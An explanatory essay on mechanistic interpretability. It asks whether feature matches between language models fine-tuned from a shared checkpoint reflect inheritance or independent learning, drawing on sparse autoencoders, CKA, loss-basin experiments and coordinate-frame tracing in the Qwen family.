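# Shared pretrained checkpoints and cross-model similarity: telling inherited features from independently learned ones

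## What does it mean for two models to share a feature, and why does a common checkpoint matter?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Much of the work is finding features, which are internal patterns that appear when the input has some recognisable property, such as being in French or containing a date. A researcher who finds a feature in one language model usually wants to know whether other models have it too, because the finding is more useful if it holds for many models.

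Suppose one team trains a general-purpose language model further on customer-service conversations, and a second team trains the same model further on computer code. Neither team's data has much law in it, but a researcher finds in both resulting models a feature that becomes active on legal language such as "hereinafter", "the plaintiff" and "without prejudice". The two features respond to the same words with nearly the same strength. The general-purpose model very probably had the feature already, and both models inherited it. If so, the feature was learned only once, and the match is not evidence that language models converge on a common way of representing legal text.

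### Checkpoints, siblings and lineages

A language model computes with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers start with random weights and adjust them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. They save the weights at intervals, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a checkpoint rather than from random values, usually on a smaller and more specialised body of text.

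A fine-tuned model's base model is the pretrained checkpoint it starts from. Two models are siblings if different people fine-tuned them separately from the same base, as in the legal example. A lineage consists of a base and every model whose weights descend from it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists several other relationships between two models: one may be a fine-tune of the other, one may be a smaller model cut from parts of the other, both may come from a common ancestor, or each may have started from its own random weights. The paper uses "independent" to describe only the ancestry of the weights, so the last case alone counts as independent, even if both models trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. A model can also remain in a lineage after a great deal of further training. Llemma, a mathematics model in the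 paper's collection, still belongs to the Llama 2 lineage although it was trained on 750 billion more tokens, equal to 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) adds an in-between category of "same-series" models, which belong to one product family and may differ a lot in size.

### Reading features out of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, and each layer takes in that vector and adds something to it. The vector between two layers is called the residual-stream activation. In Pythia-160M, a small open model widely used in research, it has 768 entries.

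A single entry seldom has one clear meaning. Models seem to represent more features than they have entries, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

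$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation for one token and $z$ is a much longer list with one activation value per feature. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$, by adding up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ in the proportions that $z$ gives. Each column is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

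$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes having many or large activation values, so that only a few features are active on any token. The variant that Gao and colleagues prefer, TopK, drops the second term and simply keeps the $k$ largest values.

In a toy example with invented numbers, activations have two entries and the SAE has three features, for legal language, dates and French. The token "plaintiff" has $x=(2.0,\,2.0)$, and $b_{\mathrm{pre}}=(0.5,\,0)$, so the encoder receives $x-b_{\mathrm{pre}}=(1.5,\,2.0)$.

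| Feature | Encoder row | Row times $(1.5,\,2.0)$ | Bias | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Date | (1, 0) | 1.5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0 |
| French | (0, −1) | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Only the legal feature is active. If its decoder column is also $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the reconstruction is $2.0\times(0.6,\,0.8)+(0.5,\,0)=(1.7,\,1.6)$. This misses the true activation by $(0.3,\,0.4)$, a squared error of 0.25. A TopK encoder with $k=1$ has no $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, so it would keep the value 2.5 and reconstruct this token exactly.

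An SAE's dictionary is its full set of directions, together with the encoder that reads them. Real dictionaries are large. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used 24,576 features for activations of 768 entries. Each dictionary is specific to the activations on which its SAE trained, so feature 4,012 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 4,012 in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also points out that an ordinary SAE cannot by itself separate what two checkpoints share from what only one of them has. Researchers therefore need a rule for pairing features across dictionaries.

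### Measures of similarity

"The same feature" can mean several things. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes models that give the same outputs, models that compute them by the same steps, models whose internal representations hold the same information, and models with individual parts that do the same specialised job. Feature comparisons mostly look for the last kind of similarity, and they test for it indirectly, by checking whether two features point in the same direction or are active on the same tokens. Neither test proves that the two features have the same effect on what the model does next.

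The cheapest measure is the cosine between decoder directions,

$$\cos(d_i,d'_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) uses it to compare dictionaries of two sizes from the same model, and finds an average best cosine of 0.940 in the first layer.

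This makes sense within one model, but across models it only makes sense if both use the same coordinate frame, meaning that a given direction has the same meaning in each. If we rotate the whole activation space of the toy model above by ninety degrees and adjust every weight to fit, the new model behaves identically and its legal feature still has the value 2.0 on "plaintiff". But the feature's direction is now $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, and its cosine with the old direction is exactly 0. There is no reason for two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same frame. Siblings start with the same frame because they start with the same weights, so a high decoder cosine between two models is already a hint of shared ancestry.

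Correlation of activations gets around the problem. The researcher runs the same text through both models, records each feature's value on every token, and asks which features rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues define the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC) of feature $i$ in model $A$ with the features of model $B$ as

$$\rho_i^{A\to B}=\max_j\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^A-\mu_i^A)(v_j^B-\mu_j^B)\big]}{\sigma_i^A\,\sigma_j^B}$$

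where $v$ is the list of a feature's values over all tokens, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. They computed it over a million tokens of web text, comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model of a quite different architecture. The models need to split text into the same tokens for this to work.

A high MPPC threshold selects for simple features. When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, the pairs scoring near 1 were mostly trivial features, active on one particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair clearly responded to the same theme, because they differed in which examples activated them most strongly.

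Some threshold is unavoidable, though, because a feature match is defined as a pair of features whose similarity exceeds it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses 0.7 for both cosine similarity and correlation. Gurnee and colleagues, who study neurons (the network's own units) instead of SAE features, require a correlation 0.5 above a baseline and admit that no principled cutoff exists. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same figure. Any percentage of "shared features" depends on the threshold chosen.

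It also depends on whether two features may claim the same partner. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that features A1 and A2 of one model have these correlations with B1 and B2 of another:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If each A-feature takes its best partner, both take B1, which counts as two matches at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching allows B1 only one partner. It picks the complete set of pairs with the highest total similarity, which here is A1–B2 and A2–B1 (1.4, against 1.0 for the alternative), and only one of those pairs clears 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm finds this set without trying every combination. It first converts the similarities so that a more similar pair gets a lower number. It then adds or subtracts constants across whole rows and columns, which doesn't change which set has the lowest total, until it can pick exactly one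 zero from each row and column.

One-to-one matching and best-partner matching both have flaws. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) imagine one network that uses six filters to cover human faces and another that uses five. One-to-one matching leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces well. Best-partner matching avoids this but can match many features to the same partner.

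A further measure skips features and compares whole representations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Put the activations of one model in a matrix $X$, with one row per example and each column shifted to have mean zero, and those of the other in $Y$. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

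where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect it asks whether examples that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The result runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if someone rotates or uniformly rescales either space, so the toy model and its rotated twin score 1. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately stopped short of ignoring every invertible linear change. They prove that an index with that much tolerance gives the same score to all representations at least as wide as the number of examples, which makes it useless there. CKA's own limitation, for present purposes, is that it gives one number per pair of layers and cannot tell anyone whether the legal feature is among the things that agree.

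### The universality hypothesis

Researchers make these comparisons largely to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that different neural networks trained on similar tasks develop the same features and mechanisms. In 2015, Li and colleagues studied this question under the name "convergent learning". They trained four image-recognition networks of the same design on the same pictures, each starting from different random weights, and then tried to match units between them. The networks were almost equally accurate (between 58.65% and 58.84%). Many units in one network had near-perfect counterparts in another, but some had none.

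In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues made universality one of three founding claims of mechanistic interpretability, according to Gurnee and colleagues. Gurnee's group then tested it in language models by comparing five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights, and found that 1–5% of neurons were universal by their standard. Researchers then used SAEs to compare features instead of neurons. Wang and colleagues did this across architectures, while Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a looser version of the hypothesis, in which individual features may differ as long as they are arranged similarly relative to each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose the boldest version in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, where they conjecture that networks of all kinds are converging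 on one statistical model of reality.

In the 2015 design, every network started from its own random weights, so no network could have inherited a feature from another. Not all later studies kept this property. Gurnee and colleagues state the general requirement that universality "must be measured over some independent dimension of variation". They reasonably include fine-tuning among the possible dimensions, but a study that varies only the fine-tuning tests whether features survive it. Lan and colleagues compare Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, two models of different sizes, and in an appendix they compare Gemma-2-9B with its own instruction-tuned version. The two comparisons produce similar-looking scores, but only the first tests whether separately trained models learn the same features.

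Huh and colleagues note that more and more systems build on a few pretrained models, but they add that this does not imply that *different* pretrained models will arrive at the same representation. They rely on other evidence for that convergence.

### Where a match can come from

In the legal example, both siblings probably inherited the feature from their base model. (A later section describes a test for this, the inheritance score, which is based on reading the fine-tuned model's feature from the base model's activations.) To support universality, the explanation would have to be independent rediscovery, in which two models learn the same feature in training they do not share.

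Sibling models can also learn the same feature independently after branching from the base. Suppose both teams had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, and both models acquired a refusal feature that the base lacked. This convergence would be evidence about what such training tends to produce, and we would lose that evidence if we discarded every match between siblings.

Separate random starting weights rule out inheritance, but other common causes remain. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web text. If two of them both have a feature for the boilerplate of one popular software licence, they learned it separately, but the match is better evidence of what is on the web than of how networks must represent language. Distillation is a more direct cause, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's outputs or internal representations.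 *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) describes methods that train the student to reduce its distance from the teacher, measured as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$. A high CKA between such a pair is just a sign that the training worked. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, the student still counts as independent of its teacher, so a test showing no shared weight ancestry does not establish that the student rediscovered the teacher's features.

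The chance floor is the similarity, or the rate of matches, that a comparison yields when no real correspondence exists. Taking the best of many candidates raises it. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, while the best of 24,576 random directions reaches about 0.15 with any given feature. The second figure is a rough estimate that assumes directions are uniformly scattered, which they are not in real dictionaries, so researchers estimate the floor from the data. Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairings. For one pair of layers in two Gemma models, properly paired features scored 0.70 on a measure of how well the feature spaces align, and randomly paired ones scored 0.009. Gurnee and colleagues replace one model's neurons with random mixtures of them and subtract the best correlation that these mixtures achieve.

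Architecture and input text can make whole representations very similar even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, against 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. A raw CKA of 0.6 is therefore not evidence of convergence unless it is compared with the score for untrained models of the same design.

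Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random starting point, and found that the SAEs shared as few as 30% of their features, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Even two identical models could therefore fail to match on most features, so a missing match is weak evidence that a model lacks the feature.

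### The common checkpoint as a confound

A confound is another possible cause of the result a study is looking for, which the study's design does not separate from the cause being studied. The researcher in the legal example wants to know whether the pressures of learning language push models towards the same features. The common checkpoint is a confound because it puts the same features in both dictionaries whether or not those pressures exist. Using more tokens or a stricter threshold does not help, because the features really are the same and better measurement will only confirm it. Similarly, when two newspapers print the same agency report, comparing the texts more closely does not provide a second source.

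In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compares interpretability researchers, who study particular models to draw conclusions about a population of models, with psychologists, who do the same with people. Trott describes each model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Siblings start fine-tuning with the same architecture and parameters, and those parameters come from the same pretraining data. Ten siblings thus give ten observations of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining. They are a good sample for claims about fine-tunes of that base, but close to a sample of one for claims about language models in general. Trott's test case is attention heads (transformer components that move information between tokens) that attend to the previous token. It uses nine random seeds in each of four Pythia sizes, so the models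 cannot have inherited these heads from shared weights.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to reuse a finding. Suppose a company builds a monitor that reads one feature, active when a user seems to be preparing a fraud, and raises an alarm above a certain value. The monitor works on three of the company's models, all fine-tuned from one base. If it works because the models inherited the feature, the company can reasonably expect it to work on a fourth model fine-tuned from that base, with the same direction and perhaps the same alarm value, as long as fine-tuning leaves the feature alone. But the company has learned nothing about another developer's model, or about its own next model if that one starts from new random weights. Evidence that separately trained models learn the feature independently would give the company some reason to look for a counterpart in those models. It still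 could not copy the monitor directly, because each new model has its own coordinate frame, and the company would first have to find the feature's direction there.

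## Why do models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay alike inside?

Two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint start with identical weights, so they also start with identical activations on any given input. Any later difference must come from fine-tuning, and how similar the models stay depends on how far fine-tuning moves them from the checkpoint.

Fine-tuning usually doesn't move a model's weights far, because it is short compared with pretraining and each step changes them only slightly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, for example, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems for 5,000 steps, after roughly 740,000 steps of pretraining. A new task also often needs only a small change. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) froze nearly all of a pretrained network and trained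 a thin slice of a weight matrix at a time, often a single row or column. They report that this matched full fine-tuning or other strong methods on language and vision tasks. Their explanation is that a pretrained network's activations already vary mostly along the directions that the new task needs. This shows only that a small change can be enough, and full fine-tuning can still move the weights further than necessary.

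### A shared activation plus two changes

Suppose we feed the same text to the base model and to siblings A and B, and look at the activation for one token at one layer. If $x_0$ is the base model's activation, the siblings' activations are

$$x_A=x_0+d_A,\qquad x_B=x_0+d_B$$

This is true by definition, because $d_A$ is simply whatever difference fine-tuning made. Now assume that each change is $r$ times as long as $x_0$, and that the changes are perpendicular to $x_0$ and to each other. That is a reasonable first guess for unrelated changes, since two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Multiplying out gives

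$$x_A\cdot x_B=\lVert x_0\rVert^2+x_0\cdot d_B+d_A\cdot x_0+d_A\cdot d_B=\lVert x_0\rVert^2$$

because the last three terms are zero. Each sibling's activation has squared length $(1+r^2)\lVert x_0\rVert^2$, so

$$\cos(x_A,x_B)=\frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

At $r=0.3$, the cosine is 0.92. At $r=1$, where the change from fine-tuning is as long as the original activation, the cosine is still 0.5, far higher than for two unrelated vectors.

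The changes may well be related, for instance because both teams trained on similar data. If the cosine between $d_A$ and $d_B$ is $c$, the formula becomes

$$\cos(x_A,x_B)=\frac{1+c\,r^2}{1+r^2}$$

| Relative size of change, $r$ | Sibling and base | Two siblings, $c=0$ | Two siblings, $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
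| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In this picture, convergence after branching corresponds to a positive $c$, which is hard to detect from the raw cosine when the changes are small. At $r=0.3$, unrelated changes give 0.92 and identical changes give 1, so nearly all of the similarity comes from $x_0$ in either case. Subtracting $x_0$ and comparing the changes directly is a better test of whether the siblings learned the same thing. The table also shows that siblings with unrelated changes are always less similar to each other than either is to the base, so if they are more similar to each other, something beyond the shared start has made them so.

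A change can also point against $x_0$ and cancel part of what the siblings share. If changes with $r=1$ cancel half of $x_0$ in both siblings and are otherwise unrelated, the cosine drops from 0.5 to 0.25.

Individual features can differ between two models even when their activations have a very high cosine, especially features that were already close to their threshold. In the toy SAE introduced earlier, the token "plaintiff" had the activation $(2.0,\,2.0)$, which gave the legal feature a value of 2.0 and left the date feature just short of becoming active. Suppose A's fine-tuning adds $(0.3,\,-0.2)$ to that activation and B's adds $(-0.2,\,0.3)$. The two results have a cosine of 0.97. The legal feature changes little, to 2.02 in A and 2.12 in B, but the date feature rises to 0.2 in A and stays at zero in B.

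### Siblings in the same loss basin

The classic evidence that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay alike comes from image recognition. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) started with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on separate sets of photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from random weights on the same images.

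They then mixed the weights of two finished networks in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ every weight is the average of its values in A and B. There is no general reason why such a mixture should work, any more than a page made of alternate words from two good essays should make sense. If it does work all the way from A to B, the two networks lie in the same basin, a region of weight space where the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is low throughout. If the loss rises in between, there is a barrier. Kwok and colleagues define its height as

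$$\max_{\lambda}\;\big[L(\theta_\lambda)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)-\lambda L(\theta_B)\big]$$

For example, if A has a loss of 0.20, B has a loss of 0.24, and the worst mixture is the midpoint, with a loss of 0.52, then the average loss of A and B is 0.22 and the barrier is $0.52-0.22=0.30$ (the numbers are invented).

Neyshabur and colleagues found essentially no barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and clear barriers between networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks shared a basin even if one had trained on clip art and the other on photographs, and in those cases performance rose towards the middle of the line between their weights. The networks trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they started from the same random weights, although those barriers were slightly lower. In these experiments, shared starting weights kept two networks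 in one basin only if those weights had already been trained.

The same study compared internal representations with CKA. These are the values for the chest X-ray networks, from the first layer through four successive groups of layers:

| Pair | First layer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned network and its base | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
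| Two networks trained from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The absolute values are far below those that other studies report for language models, so only the comparisons within the table mean much. Siblings are much more alike than networks trained from scratch. At every depth, they are also more similar to each other than either is to the base, which unrelated changes should not produce. The derivation above used cosine rather than CKA, so its argument applies only loosely here, but the two networks probably changed in similar ways because they trained on the same X-rays. The results for the clip-art networks are more mixed. In their last group, a fine-tuned network was much more similar to its base (0.50) than to its sibling (0.12).

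Distances between the weights also suggest that fine-tuning changed the siblings in related ways. Two clip-art siblings ended up 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned network was 157 units from its base. If both siblings moved 157 units, perpendicular changes would have put them $157\sqrt{2}\approx 222$ units apart, and the actual distance of 178 implies that their changes had a cosine of about 0.36. So part of the siblings' similarity comes from the checkpoint and part from training on the same pictures, but we can't work out the proportions from a low barrier or a high CKA.

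### When training runs separate

Experiments by Kwok and colleagues give a good explanation of why a shared set of random weights does so little. They train a network for a while, copy it, and alter the copy's weights very slightly. They then continue training both on the same examples in the same order, with every other source of randomness switched off. They confirm that two unaltered copies end up identical, so any difference at the end must come from the alteration.

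In small image networks, changing a single weight at the very start of training created a barrier between the two finished networks, even though the change was smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. Changes of the same size had a much weaker effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, a change had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different things, though a better reordering might exist.

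The first moments of training thus largely determine which basin a network ends up in, and models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint normally branch long after that. When Kwok and colleagues instead fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from a checkpoint saved after only 0.24% of pretraining, it was nearly as sensitive to alterations as a network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning from the end of pretraining gave loss barriers close to zero, except after large alterations.

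In a study by Kwok and colleagues, more pretraining did not always make language models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint more alike. They fine-tuned MultiBERT, an openly released version of the language model BERT, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint produced the highest barriers. They saw the same trend in OLMo-1B, fine-tuned from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. They suspect that a heavily trained model fits its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result also averages only two runs.

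This weakens the loss-basin result as a general rule about language models, but I don't think it weakens the case for inheritance much. A barrier measures how badly a *mixture* of two networks performs, so two siblings can both keep the base model's legal feature even with a barrier between them. Conversely, Kwok and colleagues found that even networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different representations.

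### The inherited coordinate frame

Every network's internal directions can be relabeled in a huge number of ways without changing its behavior. Mixing the weights of two networks therefore works only if each weight has the same role in both, which requires a shared coordinate frame like the one that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint start with.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which relabellings a transformer allows. The answer depends on a step called normalisation, which rescales the activation before each layer reads it. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use a version called RMSNorm:

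$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i=\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2+\epsilon}}\;\gamma_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the activation $h$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_i$ is a learned multiplier for entry $i$. Swapping the entries of $h=(3,\,4)$ and then reversing the sign of the first gives $(-4,\,3)$. The squares still add up to 25, so the divisor stays the same. If we also swap the two multipliers and adjust the weights that read and write these entries, the model's outputs do not change. The toy model's ninety-degree rotation was this kind of relabelling.

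An RMSNorm model with $d$ entries has $2^d\,d!$ such versions, since the entries can be in any order and each can have either sign. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the entries. The mean is 3.5 for $(3,\,4)$ but −0.5 for $(-4,\,3)$, so reversing a single sign breaks the model. The only safe changes are reordering the entries and reversing all their signs together. Other rotations require first folding the multipliers $\gamma$ into the neighbouring weights.

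Random initialisation determines which of these versions a model gets, because they all score equally well on the training objective. A fine-tuned model would leave its base's version only if two entries swapped roles and every layer that uses them changed to match at the same time, which small training steps are unlikely to achieve. Sweeney says that standard fine-tuning keeps the base's version in practice, but does not claim to prove that training can never swap two entries.

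In one of Sweeney's experiments, averaging two models' weights worked only when the models shared a frame. Both were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on news topics and the other on restaurant and business reviews. A plain average of their weights classified 91.2% of news items correctly. Sweeney then relabelled one model's entries at random, which left that model's own behaviour unchanged, and averaged again. Accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to guessing among four topics. When he estimated the relabelling from the activations and undid it, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

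### Tracing the frame through the Qwen family

Sweeney also tested whether released models keep their base's frame without any such intervention. He ran the same text through two models and correlated every activation entry of one with every activation entry of the other. Ignoring the sign of the correlations, he used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching. If the models share a frame, entry 17 of one should match entry 17 of the other. The self-match rate is the fraction of entries matched to the entry with the same number in the other model.

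His main test case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model whose weights descend from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Compared with | Relationship | Self-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Direct parent | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Same lineage | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Same lineage | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Base | Parent of the Math model | 0.896 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Separate pretraining run | 0.002 |

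These models have 1,536 entries, so 0.002 is about three matches, and a random pairing would produce one on average. The last row differs greatly from the others, even though Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 are successive generations from one developer. The smaller differences are less informative. Coder scores higher than Base, although only Base is a direct ancestor, so we can't treat the rates as a measure of how closely the models are related.

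No relabelling of entries made activations comparable across model generations. Sweeney fitted the best mapping from Qwen2-1.5B to Qwen2.5-1.5B that only reordered entries and flipped signs, and on new text it predicted activations worse than guessing their mean. Only 15 of the 1,536 entries kept the same partner and sign on all four sets of text. A general rotation did a little better, which matters for comparisons between separately trained models.

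Models in a lineage can keep the same frame even after changing a good deal. Qwen2.5-Math comes from Base by continued pretraining on mathematics, and 96.2% of its entries still match the entry with the same number in Base. But the median correlation between matched entries is only 0.300, so their values have changed a lot. By comparison, two models made by further training TinyLlama, a small open model, kept every entry in place, with average correlations of 0.87 and 0.82.

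The measurement needs plenty of text. For Base and Math, a matching from 39 tokens agreed with the one from 36,010 tokens on only 5.7% of entries, so a low self-match rate can result from using too little text. The evidence also comes from a single author and from models of at most 1.5 billion weights.

### Moving a dictionary from Base to Math

If siblings and their base share a frame, a dictionary trained on one should work at least partly on another. Sweeney trained a TopK SAE with 6,144 features, 32 of them active per token, on layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B Base and applied it to the Math model. He measured the squared reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' total squared deviation from their mean, so perfect reconstruction scores 0 and always guessing the mean scores 1.

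| Dictionary and model | Error |
|---|---|
| Base dictionary on Base | 0.301 |
| New dictionary trained on Math | 0.329 |
| Base dictionary on Math, entries left in place | 0.673 |
| Base dictionary on Math, entries reordered to fit | 0.817 |
| Base dictionary on Math, reordered with signs | 0.942 |
| Base dictionary on Math, general rotation | 1.115 |

With its entries left in place, the old dictionary explains about 33% of the variation in Math's activations, roughly half of the 67% that a new dictionary explains. Every attempt to realign the models beforehand made the fit worse. This supports the view that the frame was intact and that the extra error comes from changes in what the activations contain.

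It would be a mistake to conclude that half of the features survived. The error is a single number for 6,144 features, and it could come out the same if every feature were somewhat off or if some worked perfectly and others not at all. It also covers one layer of one unusually heavily retrained pair. (Results for other pairs come later, along with a way to score each feature separately.)

Sweeney also transferred other things between the two models, with varying success. Adding a direction for positive sentiment from Base shifted Math's outputs by 1.176 units, compared with 1.716 for a direction from Math itself. A small add-on for classifying film reviews, trained on Math, raised Base's accuracy from 54.9% to 84.4%. The same kind of add-on trained on Base raised Math's accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%.

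### When inheritance should weaken

In the derivation, inheritance weakens when the change $d$ is large relative to $x_0$ or cancels part of it. Long continued training is the clearest case, as the drift between Qwen2.5 Base and Math suggests. Tasks far from the pretraining data probably have a similar effect. Kowsher and colleagues argue that a small slice of weights is enough for familiar material, but unfamiliar material needs a larger one.

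A higher learning rate makes each step larger, so the same number of steps can carry the weights further from the base. But high rates often make fine-tuning fail, so developers who tune for performance will tend to choose rates that also preserve the base. In the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, the pretrained network did not converge on chest X-rays at a learning rate of 0.1, and on quick drawings it did clearly worse at that rate than at 0.02. Kwok and colleagues found that small image networks became less sensitive to alterations when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start of training.

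Changing the training objective should alter a model's features more than changing the training text. Instruction tuning on example answers still trains the model to predict the next token, so most of the base model's features remain useful. If developers train the model to fill in blanks in any order, as with the text-diffusion model Dream, features that helped only with next-token prediction are no longer useful, and training no longer reinforces them.

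A replaced layer starts from random weights, so it inherits nothing from the checkpoint. If it sits at the very end, as the new classifiers in the 2020 experiments did, everything before it can stay as it was. A new layer in the middle passes unfamiliar input to all the layers after it. In a transformer, though, the new layer adds its output to the vector already in the residual stream instead of replacing that vector, so the frame could survive even then.

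Similarity also depends on depth, because the activation at a late layer reflects the changes in all the layers before it. Between the chest X-ray siblings, similarity fell from 0.82 in the first group of layers to 0.16 in the last. Between the clip-art siblings, it rose before it fell (0.19, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.12), and in a transformer the length of $x_0$ may also change with depth, so $r$ need not rise steadily. A researcher who finds strong inheritance at one layer should check others before assuming it holds for the whole model.

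## How similar are models that were trained separately, and can a similarity score reveal common ancestry?

We can infer something about siblings' shared checkpoint from their similarity only if we know how similar models become when each starts from its own random weights.

### Matches across seeds and architectures

Mamba's architecture is so different from Pythia's that the two models cannot share starting weights. When Wang and colleagues looked for each Pythia-160M feature's best partner in a Mamba model of similar size, the correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of the features had a partner above 0.95. For comparison, they ran the same search on two pairs that differ less:

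| Pythia-160M compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, with new SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia-160M | SAE training and random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | All of these and architecture | 0.74 |

Even two sets of dictionaries for the same model reach only 0.81, because SAE training is itself partly random. Training the model from a new seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. But the search slightly favours Mamba, because it has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. With 24,576 features per dictionary, a Pythia feature has about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba and about 295,000 in another Pythia.

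Shared training data is a bigger problem. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and use the same tokenizer. This helps explain why the closest matches were mostly single-token features, since any two models that read the same tokens must distinguish them. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to have lower correlations. The average is therefore better evidence of how the models represent their input than of whether they form the same abstract concepts.

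Two other findings are harder to explain by the tokenizer. Matching features occur at similar relative depths, so a feature from Pythia's layer 4 usually matches one near Mamba's layer 8. The two models also have similar circuits for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, although Mamba often stores information about a token one position late.

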